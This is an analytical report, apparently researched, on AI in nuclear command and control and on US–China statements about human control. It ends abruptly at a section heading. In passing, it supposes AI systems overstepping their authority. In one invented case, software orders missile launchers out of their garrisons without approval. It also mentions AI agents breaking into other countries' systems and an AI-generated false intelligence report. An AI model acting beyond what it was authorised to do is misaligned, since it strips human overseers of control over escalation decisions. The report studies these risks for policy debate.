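# Autonomous weapons and human control over nuclear-use decisions in the Asia-Pacific

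## How a nuclear-use decision is made and where machines enter it

Six states keep nuclear forces in or facing the Asia-Pacific: the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea. In each, one person or a small group can order the use of nuclear weapons. These leaders depend on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures that detect an attack, inform leaders and carry a nuclear order to the forces. Computers have done part of this work since the early Cold War, following rules that programmers wrote. Militaries are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) that learns its rules from data, both inside NC3 and in the conventional weapons and intelligence systems around it.

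Kristensen and Korda (2026) write in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, that AI now contributes to many nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. They assume that it mainly does support work, such as predicting equipment failures, running training simulators and monitoring forces, and that it has no role in launch authority, targeting or crisis advice. No nuclear-armed state publishes enough information to confirm that assumption.

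### From detection to launch

The United States has published more about its procedure than the other five, so that procedure is the best guide to the steps any nuclear-armed state must take in some form.

The first step is detecting an attack. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a missile's engines, and ground radars later track the missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, describes both as parts of a nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) architecture of perhaps 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Detection has long relied on fixed rules, under which a signal of a certain strength and pattern sets off an alert. Machine-learning software could search for less obvious patterns. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*,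 note that AI could process large volumes of live data faster and so detect attacks or unusual activity sooner.

Officers then assess whether the signal is an attack. The American system relies on "dual phenomenology", meaning two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. Computers match the tracks and calculate where the missiles are heading, again using fixed formulas. A trained model might also estimate how likely an ambiguous signal is to be real.

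Some invented numbers show why the two sources need to be independent. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, and a sensor that never misses an attack raises a false alarm on one day in ten thousand. False alarms then outnumber real ones by a hundred to one, so only about 1 per cent of alarms are real. If a second sensor has the same error rate and wholly independent faults, an alarm from both is about 99 per cent likely to be real. But if a single AI model processes both data streams, one flaw in the model can corrupt both, and much of that gain is lost.

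Such a model would also have little training data because, as Su and colleagues point out, there have been very few nuclear crises. It could raise an alarm when there is no attack (a false positive) or miss a real one (a false negative). Tuning the detector to reduce one kind of error usually increases the other.

If the warning still appears credible after assessment, an emergency call connects the president with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other senior commanders. According to a separate Congressional Research Service briefing on launch authority, these advisers describe the possible attack and explain the options. Machines have long set up the secure links and displays for such calls. A language model, the kind of AI that produces text, could also draft the summary that the president hears. Because the call lasts only a few minutes, anything the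 summary leaves out could significantly affect the president's decision.

The prepared options are reportedly in the "football", a satchel that a military aide carries near the president. If time allows, the president can ask Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for US nuclear forces, to prepare others. Planners have long used computers to match weapons to targets. AI could revise those matches during a crisis as targets move, or propose and rank whole courses of action. Sethi (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, suggests that states might prohibit AI from generating policy options.

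In the United States, the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule that decision. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that the chairman is part of the "chain of communication" but not of the chain of command. No trained system has an acknowledged role at this step in any of the six states. However, a leader can decide in advance by ordering retaliation under set conditions, as North Korea's 2022 law provides.

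Next the president proves his identity with codes printed on a card called the "biscuit". Checking a code requires only an exact comparison, which simple machines do well, so AI has little to add and is more relevant here as a threat. Sethi warns of deepfakes, synthetic recordings that could, for instance, falsely show a national leader making a nuclear threat.

Strategic Command turns the authenticated order into instructions for the forces and transmits them through hardened satellites and relay aircraft, some of which exist to reach submerged submarines. Encryption and relaying have long been automated, and AI could help find faults or route messages around damage. Other states may use a shorter path. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) cites a study for the US-based China Aerospace Studies Institute, which concluded that Chinese nuclear orders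 would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission, the country's top military body, to the launch units. This would save time but also remove a layer of officers who might question an order.

Launch is the last step. Crews carry it out, and the missile then guides itself. Some states still require other manual work before launch. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China still stores the vast majority of its warheads apart from their launchers, so troops would first have to bring the two together. At this stage, AI could help a weapon get past defences. The extreme case would be an uncrewed nuclear vehicle that navigates by itself, such as the Poseidon torpedo, which Russia is developing. Su and colleagues believe that no autonomous nuclear system is in operation yet.

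### How many minutes are left

A missile's flight sets the limit for a leader who wants to fire back before it lands, a practice called launch on warning. The leader's share is what remains after everything else:

time to decide = flight time − (detection + assessment + briefing + authentication and transmission + launch)

A long-range missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide how to respond. How the remaining time would be divided is not public, but a plausible breakdown is two minutes for detection, six for assessment, four for assembling and briefing the conference, four for authentication and transmission, and five for the launch itself. Those steps total 21 minutes, which leaves nine for the president's decision. A missile from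 a submarine near the coast might arrive in half the time, about 15 minutes. The same steps would then take six minutes longer than the missile's flight, even with no time for the decision, so the state would have to cut steps or give up launching before impact.

The United States could give up the option of launching its nuclear weapons promptly. Its submarines at sea might well survive a first strike and its bombers can leave their bases early, so a president can wait. Critics and defenders of the prompt option have long disputed whether to keep it. Critics point to the false warnings of the Cold War and argue that a president who could not launch in haste would have to wait for better information. Defenders reply that a president can already choose to wait, that no president would be likely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack, and that having both options strengthens deterrence.

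AI could lengthen or shorten the few minutes a leader has to decide. Faster processing leaves more of a missile's flight time for deliberation. But Sethi argues that it also speeds up a conflict and presses leaders to decide sooner. She notes that President Kennedy chose a naval blockade in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 because it gave both sides time to find a political way out.

Missile flight times between Asian neighbours are much shorter, and the three estimated here are too short for the American sequence. For a ballistic missile on a minimum-energy path, a textbook approximation of the flight time is √(2R/g), where R is the distance and g is gravitational acceleration, 9.8 metres per second squared. The formula leaves out air resistance, the curve of the Earth and the powered ascent, which adds a minute or so. It gives roughly six minutes from Islamabad to New Delhi, a distance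 of about 690 kilometres, between eight and nine minutes from Pyongyang to Tokyo, and a little over three from Pyongyang to Seoul.

Cruise missiles, which fly low, can leave even less time between detection and impact. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles at Pakistani air bases. According to Su and colleagues, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming BrahMos carried a nuclear warhead. The adviser spoke for one side in the conflict, and the figure covers only the time to assess a missile already in flight. Su and colleagues still think that having so little time gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use AI to respond faster. The United States and China have more time because they are farther apart, though American bases in the region reduce that advantage.

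### Decisions just short of nuclear use

AI is likely to affect many near-nuclear decisions, which come before any nuclear order and can lead to nuclear use. One example is confirming an attack warning, because once an officer judges the signal genuine, the leader has limited time to decide how to respond. Raising the alert level is another, because a government may move its launchers out of their garrisons only to protect them, but its rival may think it is preparing to fire. Ordering a conventional strike on an enemy's missile launchers is also a near-nuclear decision, even if the commander does not know whether the launchers carry nuclear weapons.

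Nuclear and conventional forces share missiles, bases, sensors or networks. Because of this entanglement, a commander often cannot tell an attack on one from an attack on the other. Kristensen and Korda report that China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia all field missiles that can deliver either kind of warhead. One example is China's DF-26, which has a range of several thousand kilometres. Attacking such missiles in a conventional war risks destroying part of the enemy's nuclear force, and a defender who sees one coming cannot tell from its track which kind of warhead it carries. Keeping nuclear and conventional forces on the same base creates a similar difficulty even when their missiles differ.

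Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, distinguish two ways AI could affect a state's resort to force: decision support, in which software offers predictions or recommendations and people choose, and automated self-defence, in which the machine itself acts. With automated self-defence, an encounter between two uncrewed submarines could turn into a fight that neither government had chosen. Similarly, a drone swarm ordered to hunt conventional launchers might destroy a nuclear one without anyone having decided to attack a nuclear force.

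Fear of such an attack can itself do damage. Sethi notes that automated pattern recognition might expose mobile missiles, and perhaps even submarines, which states rely on to survive a first strike. A government that expects to lose them has reason to keep its weapons on higher alert. The main reason for calm, according to Sethi, is that no attacker can be certain of finding every weapon, and the chance that some survive still deters.

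### What counts as human control

Officials usually describe human control by the person's place in a "loop". The Arms Control Association's factsheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, takes its definition from the US Department of Defense. A person is in the loop if the weapon can attack only after an operator has selected the target and authorised the attack. A person is on the loop if they watch a system that acts by itself and can step in to stop it. People are out of the loop if the system acts and nobody has a part in the choice.

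Every nuclear-armed state in the region except North Korea has endorsed human control of nuclear weapons in some form. Presidents Biden of the United States and Xi of China jointly affirmed the principle in 2024. But the Arms Control Association finds that states have not agreed on definitions and that the major nuclear powers have no active talks on how to put the principle into practice. Russia objects to the phrase "meaningful human control" because international law does not define it.

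Whether a human is in the loop is also a poor measure of control on its own, because the answer depends on which loop one means. A president who gives the launch order is in the loop for that order. But if software has already filtered the sensor data, rated the threat and ranked the possible responses, people may have been only on the loop, or out of it, for everything that led to the order.

A more useful standard asks whether the person could really have decided otherwise. A United Nations report of 2024 on autonomous weapons, which Su and colleagues summarise, collected what states think operators need. The list includes sufficient information, room for judgement, the power to limit a system's tasks and targets, and the ability to interrupt it or switch it off. No government has adopted a test of this kind for nuclear decisions, but four questions capture most of what is at stake:

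- Time: after the machine has produced its result, are there enough minutes to check it against something else?
- Information: can the person see evidence that has not passed through the same software?
- Understanding: does the person know how the system reaches its results and in what conditions it fails? Many AI models are "black boxes", whose path from data to conclusion even their makers cannot fully trace.
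- Authority to refuse: can the person say no, and does the process then stop?

The authority to refuse varies by rank. An American president may decline to launch. Lower-ranking officers must follow lawful orders from a competent authority, and the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. For an officer in a warning centre, the relevant authority is the freedom to declare an alarm false.

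### Three false alarms and automation bias

That freedom has mattered. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence headquarters displayed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles. On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced warnings of incoming missiles, and the number of missiles reported kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines, but the counts made no sense and the sensors again showed no missiles.

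On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko satellite system indicated one American missile launch and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had no confirmation from radar and little time to wait for it. He reported the warning as a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, and that he did not trust such a new system. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false warning.

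In the two American cases, officers compared a computer's output with independent sensors, and a well-designed program could make the same comparison. Petrov drew on his knowledge of what a sensible enemy would do and how immature his own equipment was, neither of which was in the satellite data. On the four tests, he was short of time and information, but he understood the system's weakness and could say no. In all three cases the safeguard was somebody's readiness to doubt what the screen showed, though three alarms that ended well do not prove that people will always get it right.

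Automation bias weakens that readiness. Erskine and Miller define it as the tendency to trust, accept and follow what a computer generates. They expect language models to make it worse, because fluent answers lead users to credit the models with reasoning and judgement, which they think the models only imitate. Su and colleagues describe a gradual form, in which operators come to mistake a machine's suggestions for their own independent judgement. These operators are still formally in the loop. Habitual distrust would not solve the problem, since an officer who dismisses every alarm will eventually dismiss a real one. Experiments can measure how strong the bias is among people who handle simulated crises.

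### The region's arsenals and who commands them

The six states differ widely in the size of their forces, what they have said about striking first and how many people share the decision. In the Asia-Pacific, American nuclear protection also covers Japan, South Korea and Australia, allies that have no nuclear weapons of their own. An attack on one of them could therefore lead to a nuclear decision in Washington.

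The warhead figures below are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. They include all of each state's usable warheads, wherever they are, and exclude retired ones. India named its decision-makers in a 2003 official statement. The entry on China's decision-makers is based on outside analysis that Saalman cites.

| State | Warheads | Stated policy on first use | Who may order use |
|---|---|---|---|
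| United States | 3,700 | No pledge against it; deliberate ambiguity | The president alone |
| Russia | 4,400 | No pledge against it; the 2024 doctrine allows a nuclear reply to some conventional attacks | The president |
| China | 620 | No first use, reaffirmed in November 2025 | The Central Military Commission, under Xi Jinping |
| India | 190 | No first use, with an exception for major biological or chemical attacks | The Political Council of the Nuclear Command Authority, under the prime minister |
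| Pakistan | 170 | No pledge against it | The National Command Authority, under the prime minister |
| North Korea | 60 | The 2022 law allows pre-emptive use | Kim Jong Un |

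## The US–China statements on human control, 2024 to 2026

Between November 2024 and November 2026, the United States and China made four statements, some joint and some separate, about keeping people in control of weapons or of AI. Only the earliest, which Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima, mentions the decision to use nuclear weapons. The later statements are broader in scope but set weaker requirements for the people involved, and the known wording on human control in each comes from only one government.

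### Geneva and Lima, 2024

On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly urged China and Russia to declare that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons, as the United States, Britain and France had already done. On 14 May American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks on AI but issued no joint statement. Xi agreed to a statement on human control only after a year of "grinding diplomacy", according to the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington (CNAS 2026).

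American and Chinese experts had agreed on human control of nuclear launch decisions in unofficial talks before the presidents did. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution (another Washington think tank) and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together specialists on AI and national security from both countries. Brookings (2025) lists human control of these decisions among the points on which the two teams agreed. The specialists found early on that they lacked shared definitions, so they wrote a glossary of AI terms, published in August 2024.

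Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary echoed the point about nuclear weapons.

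Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained the agreement to reporters in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He called it the first such statement by the two countries and a basic principle to build on. He did not believe anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI. He worried about the long-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would fail to agree on anything about it. One reporter asked what had changed in Beijing, since China had refused to sign a document on the subject in Seoul a few months earlier. Sullivan replied only that the two sides did not have this agreement at their 2023 summit and now they did. He had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would keep to it.

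If Sullivan was right that neither side planned to delegate a launch, both could agree without changing any system. The sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the warning, briefing or alert that come before it. On paper, American policy also covers actions that inform the president's decision.

### China's white paper of November 2025

A year later, on 27 November 2025, China's State Council Information Office published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper on the country's general arms control policy. Its passage on military AI calls for people to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for ensuring that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control to prevent unauthorized actions". This wording returned to an older Chinese formula. The white paper does not include the Lima sentence on nuclear use.

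Nothing in the white paper withdraws the Lima commitment, though the omission could be read as a retreat, especially as China also abstained that year when the United Nations voted on AI in nuclear command. The white paper restates China's general positions and does not review its agreements with Washington. Its chapter on nuclear forces also says that units act in strict accordance with the orders of the Central Military Commission, which implies that people give those orders. In February 2026, Saalman still described the commitment as an important point of agreement between the two countries.

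The wording lets China decide for itself which weapons systems are "relevant". That category might include armed drones and conventional missiles, which the Lima sentence does not cover, but early-warning or planning software is not obviously a weapons system. The stated purpose is to prevent "unauthorized actions", which would not include a machine firing under authority its commanders gave it in advance.

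### Washington, September 2026

The United States and China did not take up the subject for most of President Trump's first year back in office. When he met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, China suggested AI as an area for cooperation, but CNAS reports that the leaders did not discuss it in depth and that no further talks followed. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, they agreed to start government talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

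In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. According to the defence-policy magazine War on the Rocks, the United States used the meeting to propose a dialogue through which the two countries could notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. At the White House on 24 September, he said both countries had the responsibility to "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control". Trump had written on social media that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’* quotes both remarks.

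The two governments published separate accounts of the talks, but both reported the same practical results: a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, another round of it in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. All three appear in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), by China's state news agency, Xinhua, and in a fact sheet the White House released late on 25 September.

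The accounts differ on human control. The Chinese readout, quoted by War on the Rocks, says that "AI must be kept under human control". The American passages on AI in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) contain no equivalent statement. They do include an agreement to call the technology "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's name for all AI. Xinhua's announcement does not mention this agreement and uses the term "artificial intelligence".

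CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that China's Foreign Ministry also announced that the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. It could matter more in a nuclear crisis than the AI channel, though the ministry's one-page text gave few details. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was not looking to open up American AI work to China.

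Neither side has explained when it would use the AI channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the kinds of incident it would cover and the form of the notifications remain unclear. Several specialists offered guesses in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) breaking into websites or other systems in the other country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for sharing those reports. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson adds that news of any incident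 involving nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

So the channel seems likely to deal mostly with civilian software that misbehaves. It would matter for nuclear decisions if such software got into a warning or command network. Officers trying to work out whether they were under attack would then have the other government's explanation as one piece of evidence from outside their own systems, though they would still have to decide whether to believe it.

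### The dialogue and the Shenzhen summits, November 2026

Bessent said in a speech in early November that the dialogue had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The two sides were still setting up the incident channel. The report gives no date, agenda or delegates for a November session. The number of sessions is also hard to establish, because China's commerce ministry had already described talks between trade negotiators in September as the first on AI, and The Korea Times took the November "exchange" to mean the coming meeting between the two presidents.

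That meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The known wording of what Trump and Xi agreed on military AI comes from a television interview that Bessent gave the next day. He described the agreement in three ways, all of which appear in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026):

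- People "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

The first version would put a person in all of the thousands of small decisions that armed forces make each day, while the last applies only to the start of a major operation. Bessent did not explain what makes an action "major". "Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", since someone who only watches a system is in some sense involved. The report quotes no Chinese official on the agreement, and Trump told NBC only that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. A treasury secretary's spoken summary is weak evidence of what Xi accepted, though it fits what China had been saying about human control.

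On the same day, Trump, Xi and President Putin of Russia issued a joint "peace declaration". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* reports that they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", as the leaders of the five recognised nuclear powers had declared in 2022. They promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but set no date for it. The newspaper's account mentions no clause on AI in nuclear command. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply.

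The three leaders also announced no talks on limiting their arsenals. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, had expired in February 2026. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed inspections, but these stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. China was never a party and has consistently refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two.

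### How the four statements compare

The table sets out which weapons and decisions each statement covers, and what it asks of a person.

| Statement | Weapons | Decisions | What a person must do | Source of the wording on control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Nuclear weapons | The decision to use them | Control that decision | Both governments |
| White paper, November 2025 | "All relevant weapons systems" | None named | Keep the systems under control and take ultimate responsibility | China |
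| Washington, September 2026 | None named; applies to AI in general | None named | Keep AI under control | China |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | None named | "Any military decisions" or "major military actions" | Be "involved" | United States (Bessent) |

None of the four provides a way to detect a breach, such as inspections, data exchanges or a duty to report. It is hard to see how any could, because the evidence would lie in software and procedures that each state keeps secret. From outside, a missile launched by a machine looks the same as one launched on a person's order. Automation bias might go unnoticed even inside the command where it occurred.

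Two invented cases show how much the statements permit.

In the first case, software works out twelve possible responses to a missile warning and shows the leader the three it ranks highest. The option to wait for another radar to report ranks fourth, so the leader never sees it and chooses a nuclear strike from the list. The leader's government could claim to have complied with all four statements. A human was involved, and a human made the decision to use nuclear weapons, as the Lima sentence requires. Planning software is hardly a weapons system, so the white paper's formula does not obviously apply. People installed the software and can switch it off, so it is arguably "under human control" in the sense of the Chinese readout from Washington.

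That claim would fail the stricter test of whether the leader could really have decided otherwise, because all the leader's information had passed through the software. But none of the statements includes that test.

In the second case, software that monitors satellite data calculates that an attack is likely and orders missile launchers out of their garrisons without an officer's approval. The Lima sentence does not apply, because raising an alert is not using a weapon. The white paper's formula might apply, because launchers are weapons systems, unless commanders had authorised the software to give such orders. The Chinese readout from Washington seems to rule out a system that nobody could stop, but perhaps not one that an officer watched and could override. The broadest of Bessent's three versions would require a person to take part. Under the narrowest, that requirement depends on whether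 moving the launchers counts as launching a "major military operation", and a government could plausibly argue that it does not.

Meanwhile, the other side sees the launchers leave but cannot tell whether a person sent them. None of the statements clearly requires a human to make this near-nuclear decision.

### The Sisson and Jiang proposals

In September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, two members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, published proposals that would fill some of these gaps. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes the proposals. Neither government has publicly endorsed them, but the Lima principle had also come up in this dialogue before the presidents adopted it.

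Sisson argues that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous program could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. The country under attack might then have minutes to judge whether its rival had ordered the intrusion, perhaps as the first step in a nuclear strike.

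Jiang proposes explicit red lines that would bar AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare infrastructure. The first ban restates the Lima principle as a prohibition, but the second is new because it covers an act that falls short of nuclear use and could still provoke it.

Entanglement makes this red line hard to draw, because an attacker may not know that a shared satellite or cable also carries nuclear orders. Each side could tell the other which networks to avoid, but that would reveal its own most valuable targets to a rival. A rule covering all military networks would avoid this disclosure, but armed forces that expect to attack such networks in wartime would be unlikely to accept it.

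Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same language to justify different degrees of machine autonomy. His red lines would not settle either of the invented cases above, because software that ranks options or raises an alert does not decide on nuclear use or attack a command network. A definition could settle both if it specified how much time and independent information the person must have, and which decisions it applied to. Such a definition would be hard to negotiate because both governments would have to discuss how their own warning and planning systems work.

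His last proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other might mistake that response for an attack and retaliate. Over the hotline, a government could explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation before the other side treated it as deliberate.

The existing US–China military hotline has a discouraging record. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon that Washington considered a spying device crossed the United States. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". Automated exchanges between computer networks could escalate in minutes, so a hotline would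 help only if Beijing let duty officers pass on basic facts before the leadership had decided on a position. The planned memorandum on crisis communications could include such an agreement.

### Whether unverifiable statements help

The article in War on the Rocks makes the main case for the Washington agreements. It concedes that the dialogue and channel would not restrain either country's AI and have no means of verification or enforcement. But it argues that there is little prospect of arms control, because New START is gone and AI is changing too fast for states to accept limits on it. It therefore evaluates the agreements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misreading each other.

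Such measures have worked between enemies before. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, and the United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 they agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres, and in 2013 they extended the centres' role to cyber incidents. President Obama used the link between the centres in October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election. These measures required only a shared wish to avoid a war by accident, not mutual trust, and the article argues that Washington and Beijing share that wish today. It reports that in spring 2026, during the American military operation against Iran, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China.

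The article also argues that shared expectations can give early warning. Once two states have described how they will behave, each can treat a departure by the other as a sign that something is wrong. This works for troop movements or missile tests, which a rival can see, but much less well for human control, because a rival cannot see whether a person or a program made a decision. The Cold War examples are also mostly procedures for sending messages, so they are better evidence for the incident channel than for statements of principle.

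Confidence-building measures are easy to abandon, too. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. The article also warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself.

The main objection to the statements, and Jiang's worry, is that both governments can accept the same words but mean different things by them. This has happened before. In 2015 they agreed not to steal trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to their companies. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* counts that pledge as a failure because neither side trusts the other to judge intent. At the Beijing summit of May 2026, the two governments endorsed "strategic stability", which they define differently, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed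 to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

A misunderstanding about human control could do more harm than having no agreement. If American officers believed, because of these statements, that a person in China approves every change in alert level, they would be more likely to read an alert raised mistakenly by Chinese software as deliberate preparation for war. Without the statements, they might have considered a malfunction.

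Defenders can argue that precise agreements begin with vague principles, as Sullivan did in 2024. Two years later, the evidence is mixed. The wording on control has become looser since Lima, and nobody has defined it. But the two governments now have a dialogue, as well as plans for an incident channel and a military memorandum. None of these existed when Biden left office, and the governments could use any of them for more detailed talks.

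Specialists disagree about what those talks should aim for. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, wants agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this would turn a dialogue about risk into something like an arms control negotiation. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, whose views appear in *China US launch AI dialogue*, would start from the nuclear consensus, extend it to Britain, France and Russia, and work out detailed methods for assessing and controlling the risks. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic, so he thinks Washington and Beijing will have to agree on which uses to rule out.

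## The American rule of a human in the loop

American policy requires human involvement in informing, making and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons, while the agreement with China in Lima covers only the decision itself. Two administrations and Congress have each written a version of this rule, and the versions differ in how much of the process they cover.

### Four versions of the rule

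In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert panel created by Congress, urged the government to affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France made a broader commitment, promising "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. They made it in a joint paper submitted to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-armed states and commits its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons.

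Two months later the Biden administration repeated the promise in its Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy. The new wording required a human "in the loop" and extended the rule to decisions to end nuclear use. Congress wrote a narrower version into Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, under which AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

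The Trump administration published no posture review in 2025, so in February 2026 Saalman could not tell whether the 2022 rule still applied. In May the administration restated the rule, with small changes, in a national report for the 2026 NPT review conference. The United States also held a side event at the conference to discuss the report. The table uses the Arms Control Association's quotations from each text.

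| Text | Informing the decision | Executing it | Ending nuclear use | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-power paper, August 2022 | "All actions critical to" it | "All actions critical to" it | No explicit mention | Joint political commitment |
| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | "All actions critical to" it | "All actions critical to" it | Yes | Biden administration policy |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | No | "Positive human actions" | No explicit mention | Statement of policy in a federal law |
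| National report, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Trump administration policy |

None of the four versions of the rule expressly requires a human to make the decision itself. The drafters took that for granted and wrote of decisions "by the President" or of "sovereign decisions". But all four require human involvement in executing the decision, so they rule out automatic retaliation, in which a machine launches on orders that the president gave in advance.

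Nobody can call back a ballistic missile after launch, so a president who wanted to end nuclear use would have to cancel strikes that had not begun and recall bombers already in the air. Under the posture review and the 2026 report, people must take part in these actions too.

"Informing" is the hardest word to interpret. Computers already process every satellite signal before an officer sees it, so the rule can hardly require a person at every step. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop does not help much, because it is about choosing targets, which warning systems do not do. The rule might require a person to check the sensor data independently, or only to read the software's conclusion to the president.

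The 2022 texts limit the requirement to "critical" actions but do not list those actions. The 2026 report drops the word "critical", which could make the rule broader. But it also drops the words "all actions", so a government could argue that one person somewhere in the process is enough.

Washington has not insisted on the broad wording everywhere. It endorsed nearly the same sentence at an international summit on military AI in Seoul in 2024, but a similar clause in the first draft of the State Department's 2023 declaration on responsible military AI was missing from the published version. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, points out the omission in his speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026).

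### Why a rule on execution is not enough

Section 1638 is the only one of the four texts that Congress has enacted. Its clause on human action is the narrowest of the four because it covers only the execution of the president's decision, which starts after the decision has been made.

Suppose a trained model combines infrared and radar data, classifies the result as an attack by forty missiles, and generates the summary that a general reads to the president. The president orders retaliation, officers check the codes and pass on the order, and crews turn their keys. Humans take positive action at every step of the execution, but the crews have neither the information nor the authority to reassess whether the attack is real.

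The clause therefore protects against a launch that no president ordered, but does little to prevent one that a president orders because of a false warning. In the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, the error arose in the warning system, and officers caught it before any leader had to decide. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) makes the same objection to the Lima sentence.

The executive branch's wording would close this gap if "informing" meant a real check by someone who could see independent evidence. But a president can change that wording without Congress's approval, which is one reason Kimball considers national policies and executive orders inadequate and wants legislation.

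### AI in American nuclear command

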